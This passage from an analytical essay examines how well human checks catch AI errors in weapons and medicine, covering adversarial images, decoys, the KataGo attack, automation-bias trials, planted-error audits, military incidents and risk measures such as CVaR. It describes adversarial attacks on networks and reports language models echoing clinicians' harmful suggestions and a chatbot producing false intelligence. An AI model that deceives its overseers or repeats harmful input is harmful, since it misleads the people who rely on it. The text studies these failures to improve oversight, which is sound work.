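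A third study, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), found a far larger effect. The researchers used adversarially trained networks to design the changes to the pictures. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. At the highest strength tested, about 90 percent of their answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, against 11 percent by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. The changes had to be about twice as strong to affect people as much as they affected a similar adversarially trained network.

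| Study | Effect on people | Effect on networks |
|---|---|---|
| **Elsayed and colleagues, brief viewing** | Errors rise by 4 to 9 points | Fooled 57% to 89% of the time |
| **Veerabadran and colleagues, faintest patterns** | 52% choose the intended picture | 85.3% choose the intended picture |
| **Gaziv and colleagues, strongest changes** | About 90% of answers change | Same effect at about half the strength |

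The strongest changes in the last study were ten times larger than those used to harden the networks. Some also drew recognisable features of the new animal into the picture, so it is debatable whether people who reported that animal were wrong. Still, the result limits how much anyone can rely on human eyesight. People in the same experiment were strongly affected by changes designed against hardened networks, but hardly at all by those designed against ordinary networks. Hardening a weapon's software may therefore force an enemy to use stronger, more visible tricks that are also more likely to fool the operator.

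### Whether people can guess the machine's mistake

A supervisor who could predict how a machine would misread a picture could more easily catch the error. Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can make such predictions, using patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network had labelled as familiar objects. Given the network's label and a random alternative, people picked the network's label 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. They also did better than chance when choosing among 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to machine mistakes than most researchers had assumed.

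Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and the machine. Zhou and Firestone had reported that, in the test with 48 labels, about 90 percent of people agreed with the machine more often than chance, but a person had to match it on only 2 of 48 pictures to be counted as agreeing. By that standard, 45 percent of blindfolded people would also have been counted. The average person matched the machine on about 10 percent of pictures, against 2 percent by chance.

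Dujmović and colleagues also ran a new experiment with more plausible alternatives. For example, the machine classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and the alternatives included a table lamp and a lighter. With four such options, people matched the machine 28.5 percent of the time, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. People can see that an orange shape might suggest something hot or glowing, but they can't reliably predict which label the machine will assign. An operator is more likely to notice that a machine has been deceived by judging the scene independently than by trying to predict the software's label.

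### Decoys, tyres and forged voices

Most deception in war does not involve subtle patterns. During NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, Yugoslav forces made fake artillery out of logs and old truck wheels, and stretched plastic sheeting across a river to imitate a bridge, which NATO aircraft attacked repeatedly. American officials first claimed 120 destroyed tanks, and NATO later said it had confirmed hits on 93. In 2000, Newsweek reported that an American air force team searching on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks. Decoys don't explain the whole gap, since pilots also misjudged damage and the Yugoslav army could have removed wrecks. But trained people with good sensors were fooled many times, and nobody could check properly until the war ended.

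Ukraine has used the same method against Russia. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. From a drone, the copies looked real enough to convince whoever was choosing the targets. These cases support Heller's point that an enemy's ability to deceive machines proves nothing unless people would have done better.

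Other tricks probably affect machines more than people. Russian crews have laid car tyres over the wings of parked bombers. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many image-recognition programs had trouble identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The tyres break up the outline that a program compares with its stored images, whereas a person sees an aircraft with tyres on it. (Some observers thought that the tyres were there to protect the bombers from drones.)

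Deception can also target people directly. In 1943, British intelligence put forged letters on a corpse and let it wash ashore in Spain, which helped convince German commanders that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily. In March 2022, a forged video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and Zelensky answered with a real video the same day. Two years later, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals impersonated several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier message but stopped doubting it after seeing several familiar faces, which seemed to be separate confirmations but were all faked by the same criminals.

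A machine may be harder to fool in such cases. A program that only compares a ship's reported position with radar will produce the same result whether the report comes in an admiral's voice or a stranger's. But a language model that summarises incoming reports may pass on a forged one and leave out the strange details that would have made a person suspicious.

### Comparing the two

Five questions help to compare how deception affects machines and people:

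| | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| **What does the trick cost?** | Finding it may be expensive, but reusing it is cheap | Decoys can be cheap, but a false story may need long preparation |
| **Does it work on others?** | On nearly all copies, and sometimes on other systems | On many people who see the same evidence |
| **Does it work again?** | Until engineers change the system | Until people learn of it |
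| **How soon does anyone notice?** | Possibly only when the harm is done | Within hours, or only after the war |
| **How well do they recover?** | One update can protect every copy, but variations may still work | Warnings spread unevenly but can cover variations |

Attacking KataGo took only 14 percent of the computing used to build it, but that was still a large amount, and the attackers could query a copy as often as they liked. An enemy without a copy of a secret weapon's software would find this harder. Once the attack had been discovered, repeating it took only the time needed to learn a few game records. A wooden launcher used to deceive people costs little compared with the cruise missile it attracts.

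Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of its games against two other superhuman Go programs. But people who understood its strategy could adapt it and regularly beat several other programs. Human eyesight also varies less than one would expect from the argument for human diversity. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, the majority view predicted an individual's answer about 86 percent of the time, so a picture that misleads one person will probably mislead most others.

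A fixed program makes the same mistake each time an opponent repeats a trick. A person who has lost to a trick usually watches for it afterward, but unless crews share what they learn, a new crew may attack the decoy that the last one learned to ignore.

KataGo's confidence stayed high until it was too late, so an operator relying on a confidence score would have had no warning. People can notice that something seems odd, as the Arup employee did at first. Neither confidence scores nor human suspicion is reliable, and NATO's experience in 1999 shows that a deception may last a whole campaign if nobody can inspect the target.

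Engineers could protect every copy of KataGo against the first ring attack with one new network, but another version of the ring beat that network. Tseng and colleagues say that people find the different rings about equally easy to defend against, so a single explanation covers them all. However, warnings can also cause errors. Soldiers who have heard of one false surrender may shoot at people who are really surrendering, and evaluators who count only successful deceptions will miss these errors. Evaluators should therefore mix honest cases with deceptive ones, and test people both before and after a warning.

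### When the enemy has to fool both

If a strike needs approval from both the machine and a person, an enemy who wants to cause a wrongful strike has to fool both. Suppose a trick fools the machine 90 percent of the time and a person with an independent view of the scene 10 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, the trick succeeds 9 percent of the time. The person is most likely to stop a trick that relies on a faint pattern that means nothing to people. Requiring both approvals gives much less protection against a good decoy, because its shape can fool both the machine and the person.

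The agreement rule also misses any missile that fools either judge, which helps an enemy who wants to hide one. If the disguise fools the machine half the time and the person 20 percent of the time, again independently, the missile gets through 60 percent of the time. If either could order the shot, it would get through only 10 percent of the time, but any trick that fooled one of them could cause a wrongful strike. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the enemy gains more from provoking a shot or from preventing one.

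All of this assumes that the operator sees something the machine has not already interpreted. Many operators see a map with a red symbol marked "hostile". If they look only at that symbol, they can't notice the tyres, the odd pattern or the wooden wheels. The trick in the first example would then succeed close to 90 percent of the time, as if nobody were checking. A raw image helps only if the deception is visible in it and the operator has enough time to look. If the machine's decision and the operator's picture both come from a false radar signal, the operator needs another source, such as a separate camera or a call to the unit on the ground. The operator also can't correct a missed target if the software has removed it from the screen.

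Evaluators can measure this by giving two groups of similar operators the same deceptive and honest cases. One group sees only the machine's processed picture, and the other also sees the raw images and a second source. If the first group stops few of the deceptions and the second stops most of them, the army should change the display before it changes the operators. If neither group stops them, the enemy only has to fool the machine.

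## Finding out what the human check really catches

An operator with a raw image and enough time could stop many of a machine's errors. Two rates show whether operators do: the share of the machine's errors they catch, and the share of its correct decisions they needlessly override. In the earlier example, the weapon makes one severe error in 10,000 decisions, and that error does 200 units of harm. A check that adds 150 needless overrides over those decisions is worth having only if it catches more than 75 percent of the severe errors.

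As in the second round of the paired audit, evaluators have to measure both rates while the person and the machine work together.

### Planting known errors

In ordinary service, errors are rare and nobody knows at the time which proposals are wrong, so evaluators have to plant known errors. They start with cases where they are certain of the right answer, including the machine's saved severe errors. They mix these with a much larger number of correct proposals, shuffle them, and show them to operators on the real display at real speed. For each proposal, they record whether the operator stopped it and how long that took, counting a veto that arrives after the launch as a miss.

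Airports do something like this every day. Software called threat image projection adds pictures of guns and bombs to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

Suppose a trial of an air-defence crew gives these invented results:

| Machine's proposal | Shown | Stopped by the operators |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 3,000 | 45 (1.5%) |
| **Ordinary error** | 240 | 168 (70%) |
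| **Severe error** | 60 | 18 (30%) |

The operators caught 186 of the 300 errors, or 62 percent, but they caught severe errors at only half that rate. Reporting only the overall figure would therefore overstate how well they protected against severe errors.

Sixty severe errors are enough to show that this check is poor, since the true catch rate is plausibly between 20 and 43 percent. Confirming that a check is good takes more errors. If the operators had caught 48 of the 60, the plausible range would be 68 to 88 percent, so the true rate could still be below the required 75 percent. At the same catch rate, evaluators would need about 300 severe errors for the whole range to be above 75 percent. The rate of needless overrides is easier to measure because there are many correct proposals, and its plausible range here is already only 1.1 to 2.0 percent.

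A second group of operators should judge the same cases without the machine. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell whether people who missed an error were following the machine or would have been wrong anyway.

### Trials in which the machine was wrong on purpose

Most of the trials come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

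| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists caught, and even the most experienced group caught fewer than half. The middle column shows that radiologists also overrode about a fifth of the correct suggestions. If 30 percent of suggestions were wrong, accepting every one would give 70 percent accuracy, compared with about 62 percent for the inexperienced radiologists and about 71 percent for the very experienced. If only 5 percent were wrong, accepting them all would give 95 percent, compared with about 80 percent for the very experienced group.

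This strongly supports Heller's view that a human supervisor can make a good system worse. But the calculation counts every wrong rating equally, and a rating that is one step too cautious does far less harm than a missed cancer.

Teaching people about AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the physicians chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

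The physicians who received planted errors scored 73.3 percent for their reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 percent of the time, against 90.5 percent for the others, an adjusted gap of 18 points. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than these average gaps. The trial does not give a catch rate. It compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice, so part of the gap may be help that the first group missed rather than harm from the errors.

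*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below their baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when a machine's output is harder to check. Giving them the machine's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations.

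Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, describe a larger experiment on intensive care in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to rate their concern about patients in 10 historical cases. Some participants worked without AI. Others saw a predicted chance of an emergency, notes on the patient's vital signs, or both.

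The researchers measured how much more concern the nurses showed for emergency patients than for other patients. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, this difference was 53 to 67 percent larger than without AI. When they were most misleading, it was 96 to 120 percent smaller. A 100 percent drop means that nurses were equally concerned about both groups, and a larger drop means that they were more concerned about the non-emergency patients. Yet nurses without AI had handled these cases easily. Nurses could see the vital signs in every condition, and adding the AI's notes to its predictions made no significant difference.

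An average would hide this. If nine in ten predictions are good and bring a gain of 60 percent, and the rest are misleading and bring a loss of 108 percent, the average is still a gain of 43 percent. It turns negative only when more than a third of predictions are misleading. Morey and his colleagues therefore want evaluators to report results separately for cases where the machine does well, struggles and fails. In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey says the people and the AI together have to "cope with a poor-performing AI algorithm".

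Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. In the trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could not distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly. These physicians evidently did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

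### People who trust the machine too little

Reviewers can also make decisions worse by overriding the AI needlessly. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomized study of 227 radiologists in a talk reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI beat 78 percent of the radiologists on a standard measure of how well a reader separates patients with a disease from those without it. But giving the radiologists its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. The physicians in the NOHARM study likewise left out good recommendations that the AI had given them.

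Over-trust and under-trust can occur in the same group and partly cancel in an average. A crew that accepts half of the machine's errors and rejects a few percent of its correct proposals needs help with both problems. A warning to "be more sceptical" may lead it to accept fewer errors but reject more correct proposals. Rajpurkar suggests letting the AI read the cases where it is confident, leaving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure. That could prevent many needless overrides, but it removes the human check in cases where the machine is confidently wrong, as KataGo was when it lost its ring-shaped groups of stones.

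### Who should judge first

One way to protect a person's judgment is to record it before they see the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order in which opinions were given with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 customised for diagnosis. Some physicians saw the AI's opinion first. Others wrote down their own, then saw the AI's and could revise. In both groups, the system could also show where the two opinions agreed and differed.

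Physicians scored 75 percent with ordinary references, 82 percent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 percent when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87 percent. The difference between 82 and 85 percent could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

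So judging first may lower average accuracy somewhat when the machine is good. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their result doesn't show which order works better when the machine is badly wrong. Judging first does leave a record of the initial answers, which lets researchers find the cases that got worse even when the average improved. In the second-opinion group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's advice and fell in 12. Eleven of those 12 fell by a single point out of four.

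The order also affects the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently, but its recommended next steps included all of the physician's in 52 percent of sampled cases when it could see the physician's answers, compared with 24 percent when it answered first. An operator who types in a suspicion before asking for the AI's opinion may therefore get an answer that repeats the suspicion.

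Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. They gave the models notes from an imagined clinician who had missed the right diagnosis and proposed some harmful steps. With these notes, the models listed the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The models also repeated 32 percent of the proposed steps that could have killed the patient. When the researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, that share fell to 5 percent. It is simpler to hide the person's judgment from the machine, as in the paired audit.

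To settle the disagreements, Amoei and colleagues recommend sending them to a second clinician who has seen neither answer. In their invented hospital, exactly one of the two answers was wrong in 14 percent of cases, so the second clinician would have to read about one case in seven. That is often feasible in a hospital but usually not in a battery under attack.

### What the pooled studies add

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

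As machines improve, more jobs will fall into the second group, which weakens the case for defending a human check by average accuracy. The experiments are less conclusive about severe errors, because most of them weighted all mistakes equally or nearly so.

The evidence on doctors who use language models is much thinner. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria, and could pool just two on diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy with AI was 1.59 times as high as without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74 times, so the result is consistent with either a large drop or a large gain. In studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a doctor did not always help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues want future trials to prioritize safety and errors.

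### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

In the invented trial above, one proposal in 11 was wrong. A good machine errs far less often, and people miss a larger share of things that appear rarely. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

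The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

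Their catch rate was 88 percent in the special session and 70 percent in ordinary work. In the weapon example, the check would be worthwhile at 88 percent but not at 70 percent. People who rarely see a target also demand more evidence before reporting one, so they raise fewer false alarms. A trial with too many planted errors may therefore overstate both the catch rate and the rate of needless overrides.

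The remedy is to plant errors at a low rate, as Evans and her colleagues did, but this makes the test long. At one severe error per 200 proposals, planting 300 errors takes 60,000 proposals, or 1,000 hours of checking at one proposal a minute.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the machine's errors become rarer, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. As a simplified example, suppose that checking a case properly takes effort that an operator values at 10 cents. The employer learns about a skipped check only if a machine error gets through, and then withholds the pay for that case. An operator who skips the check saves 10 cents of effort but loses the pay if the machine erred. For checking to be worthwhile, the pay must be at least 10 cents divided by the machine's error rate, which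 is $10 a case if the machine errs once in 100 cases and $1,000 if it errs once in 10,000.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation may rationally drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable machine that keeps people alert. They recommend machines that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

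If the employer keeps planting errors in one case out of 50, pay of $5 a case is enough to keep the operator checking, however reliable the machine is. The operator also sees errors more often, which should raise the catch rate for real ones. On a live weapon, the planted target must never be able to trigger a launch. Soldiers have stronger reasons to stay attentive than a fee per case, but a crew that has watched a machine be right for six months faces the same temptation to stop checking.

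### Petrov and the Patriot crews

No army is known to have published catch rates from trials like these for its own weapons, so the debate over military checks relies on a few famous cases. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Stanislav Petrov is presumably the kind of person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop.

Petrov later said he decided within about five minutes that the five reported missiles were a false alarm. No second sensor could help him in that time, because Soviet ground radars could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon. But he could consider how new the satellite system was and what a real attack would probably look like, which was information the system itself did not use. His job was to report attacks, and others would decide how to respond, so he could also stop the error without destroying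 anything or disobeying an order to fire.

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, killing both airmen, had far less information. Their system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew sent it an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the British military inquiry, published in 2004, they had about a minute to decide. Their battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had held fire a little longer.

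The human check was weaker still in the second shootdown, on 2 April. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile and ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. There was no missile, and the battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. People took part in the sequence, but none of them decided to shoot at that target.

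Waiting for better evidence can also be dangerous. Patriot batteries intercepted real Iraqi missiles in that war, and a crew that waits a minute when one is incoming may not survive. A test of such a crew has to include both real missiles and contacts misidentified as missiles.

### Minab and the Chinese ship

On the first day of the Iran war in 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating describes outdated data as the likely cause. The data had gone into the Maven Smart System, an AI command system that Palantir built for the Pentagon, but the system's role in choosing the target remains in question. It is also unclear what the people who approved the strike saw, or how long they had. American forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long people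 spent on each target, because many of them worked in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before.

If old data was the cause, a careful officer reading the same file would probably have approved the strike too. A recent photograph of the site might have exposed the error, and a second machine could have compared that photograph with the file as well as a person could. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed the system to review its underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

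People did catch the error in the case of the Chinese ship. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the source of this account, relies on anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

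CNN reported that in the spring of 2026, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) explains that the analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders are used to treating as reliable. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and halted the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was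 carrying.

The officials who stopped the operation went back to the evidence instead of rereading the report. They also had time, because a ship moves slowly and a boarding party can turn around. But others had already accepted the report and launched aircraft because of it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

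None of these cases shows what share of errors the human check catches. Nobody has published how many other AI-assisted reports were wrong, or how many correct ones officials delayed. The public mostly hears about errors that somebody stopped dramatically or that killed many people.

### Conditions for a useful catch rate

A person checking a machine needs evidence that does not come from it, but having that evidence is not enough. The radiologists had the mammograms and the nurses had the vital signs, yet many still followed the wrong advice, and so did Shi and colleagues' volunteers with AI help. Comparing operators who have a second source with operators who don't, as in the deception trials, would show whether they use it.

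Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's answer should help, because the person then has to look at the evidence. It also takes time. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent about a minute longer per case when they judged first, although that difference could be due to chance. The Patriot crew had only a minute. For very fast decisions, an army may have to let operators study a contact before the machine classifies it, or accept that the human check will catch little.

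Reviewers also need enough time to find the kind of error in question. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024, citing anonymous Israeli officers, that people approving targets from an AI system called Lavender sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account. Keating notes that the system reportedly erred up to 10 percent of the time. If the check was as described, it would have caught almost none of the men wrongly identified as fighters, because confirming that a target is a man doesn't test whether he is a fighter.

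Operators need authority to stop the machine, and they must be able to use it without ruining their careers. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm. An officer who sees a colleague reprimanded after being right will expect worse for a veto that turns out to be wrong. Armies can address this pressure by including needless overrides in every exercise and treating reasonable ones as expected, since a right of veto in the manual won't remove the pressure.

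Practice with the machine's failures is probably the cheapest improvement, though the evidence for it is indirect. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, and a training course in which the machine always works may have the same effect. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep noticing rare ones afterwards. Crews could do the same at the start of a shift, using saved errors from the machine they are about to supervise. Evaluators would then need to measure both rates again several hours later, because an operator who has just seen 20 false targets may suspect another in an ordinary airliner's radar track, and may also doubt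 the machine when it correctly identifies a real missile.

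## Choosing a decision rule that gives weight to severe losses

After measuring the catch rate, evaluators still need a rule for weighing a small chance of a very large loss against frequent small losses. Different rules can lead to different choices from the same numbers.

Suppose an army can run its air defence with a machine alone, with the machine and a human check, or with crews alone. Every campaign brings some ordinary errors. There is also a small chance of a common-mode failure that makes many batteries fire at friendly aircraft, at an additional cost of 10,000 units. These invented figures describe the three options:

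| | Cost of ordinary errors | Chance of a common-mode failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine alone** | 100 | 1% |
| **Machine with human check** | 180 | 0.4% |
| **Crews alone** | 300 | 0.5% |

The human check catches 60 percent of the machine's common-mode failures, but needless overrides and delays add 80 units to the cost of every campaign. Crews can also fail together, as the Allied gunners did off Sicily. For simplicity, ordinary errors cost the same in every campaign, so each option has only two possible outcomes. Six rules then give these results:

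| Rule | Machine alone | With human check | Crews alone | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected loss** | 200 | 220 | 350 | Machine |
| **CVaR, worst 1% of campaigns** | 10,100 | 4,180 | 5,300 | Check |
| **Expected squared loss** | 1.03 million | 0.45 million | 0.62 million | Check |
| **Buchak's risk-weighted loss** | 299 | 260 | 400 | Check |
| **Failure probability below 0.5%** | Fails | Passes | Fails | Check |
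| **Worst possible loss** | 10,100 | 10,180 | 10,300 | Machine |

The expected loss for the machine is 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 200. Daniel Bernoulli wrote in a 1738 paper, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), that mathematicians had agreed on this method since they first studied risk. By this rule the human check isn't worth having, because it costs 80 units and prevents an average loss of 60.

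### Averaging the worst campaigns

Banks and their regulators have long used a measure called value at risk to keep track of large losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. With the machine alone, there is a 99 percent chance that the loss will be no more than 100. Its value at risk at that level is therefore 100, and the possible loss of 10,100 doesn't show up at all. A slightly different level gives a very different picture:

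| Chosen probability | Machine alone | With human check | Crews alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | 100 | 180 | 300 |
| **99.5%** | 10,100 | 180 | 300 |
| **99.9%** | 10,100 | 10,180 | 10,300 |

An army that minimised value at risk would choose the machine at 99 percent, the check at 99.5 percent and the machine again at 99.9 percent. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), Rockafellar and Uryasev criticise this instability, but they consider it an even more serious fault that the measure does not show how large the losses beyond the threshold might be. At 99.5 percent, the check's value at risk would be 180 whether a common-mode failure caused a loss of 10,000 units or 10 million.

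Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst outcomes, up to a stated share such as 1 percent. For the machine, the worst 1 percent of campaigns all have a common-mode failure, so the average is 10,100. With the human check, only 40 percent of the campaigns in the worst 1 percent are failures and the other 60 percent are ordinary, so the average is 0.4 × 10,180 + 0.6 × 180 = 4,180. For crews, the worst 1 percent is half failures and half ordinary campaigns, which gives 5,300.

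Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a formula that works without sorting the losses first. If *L* is the loss and *s* is the share of outcomes to average, then CVaR is the smallest value that

*t* + (average of the amount by which *L* exceeds *t*) / *s*

can take for any threshold *t*. For the check, the best threshold is 180. The loss exceeds it by 10,000 in 0.4 percent of campaigns, an average excess of 40, so CVaR is 180 + 40/0.01 = 4,180. The formula is useful when evaluators have thousands of simulated campaigns and many possible designs, because a computer can search for the best design and the threshold at the same time.

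Their first paper assumed that losses vary smoothly. The second deals with losses concentrated at particular values, as they are here. Because of this concentration, two shortcuts wrongly put the machine first. Averaging only the losses above the value at risk gives 10,100, 10,180 and 10,300, while averaging all losses at or above it gives 200, 220 and 350.

The share of outcomes doesn't need to be chosen precisely in this example, because the check has the lowest CVaR for any share between about 0.4 and 75 percent. With a smaller share, the average includes only the failures, and the machine's CVaR is 80 units lower. With a share near 100 percent, CVaR is close to the expected loss, which is also lower for the machine.

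CVaR should not be the only rule, however, because it leaves out losses outside the worst share. Suppose the human check caught only 1 percent of the machine's common-mode failures. Its CVaR over the worst 1 percent would be 10,080, still slightly better than the machine's 10,100, although the check would add 80 units of loss to nearly every campaign and prevent almost none of the failures. An army can avoid this by setting a limit on expected loss, say 250 units, and choosing the option with the lowest CVaR among those that meet it. The check with a 1 percent catch rate would exceed the limit, with an expected loss of 279. The check with a 60 percent catch rate would meet it, and would reduce CVaR by 5,920 while raising expected loss by only 20 units.

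### Coherent measures of risk

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues set out four properties that a measure of risk should have:

- If one option loses at least as much as another in every case, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the risk by that cost.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two activities together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.

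A measure with all four properties is called coherent. Value at risk lacks the last one, because the figure for a combined risk can exceed the sum of the figures for its parts. Suppose the army uses the human check in three regions, where failures are independent of each other. Each region has a value at risk of 180 at the 99 percent level, for a sum of 540. But the chance that at least one region suffers a common-mode failure is 1 − 0.996³, or about 1.2 percent. This is above the 1 percent limit, so the value at risk for all three regions together is 10,540. If each regional commander reported only the local figure, headquarters would have no sign of this danger.

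CVaR does not have this problem. Each region's CVaR over the worst 1 percent is 4,180. These sum to 12,540, but the CVaR for the three regions together is about 10,590, because they are unlikely to fail in the same campaign. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, criticises value at risk for failing to reflect the benefit of this kind of diversification.

*Subadditivity re–examined*, a paper from the Financial Markets Group, tested value at risk in theory and in simulations and found that it has the fourth property in most practical applications. The paper finds no reason to adopt a more complicated measure only for the sake of coherence. That may be good advice for a bank whose gains and losses vary smoothly from day to day, but value at risk breaks down in cases like an air-defence system that nearly always works and occasionally fails on a huge scale.

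Expected loss, CVaR and the worst possible loss are all coherent, but they don't all lead to the same choice in the example, so coherence alone isn't enough to choose a rule.

### Making large losses count for more

An army can also keep using expected loss but give large losses more weight. Bernoulli argued that the value of a gain depends on how much a person already has, so a second thousand ducats is worth less than the first. Economists call the value of an outcome to a person its utility, and the corresponding rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. By the same reasoning, each additional unit of loss reduces utility more than the one before.

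Squaring each loss is a simple way to give severe losses more weight. A loss 100 times as large then counts 10,000 times as much. For the machine, the expected squared loss is 0.99 × 100² + 0.01 × 10,100², or 1.03 million, and the check has the lowest expected squared loss of the options. Any power above about 1.09 would also put the check ahead of the machine, so even a slight extra weight on large losses is enough here.

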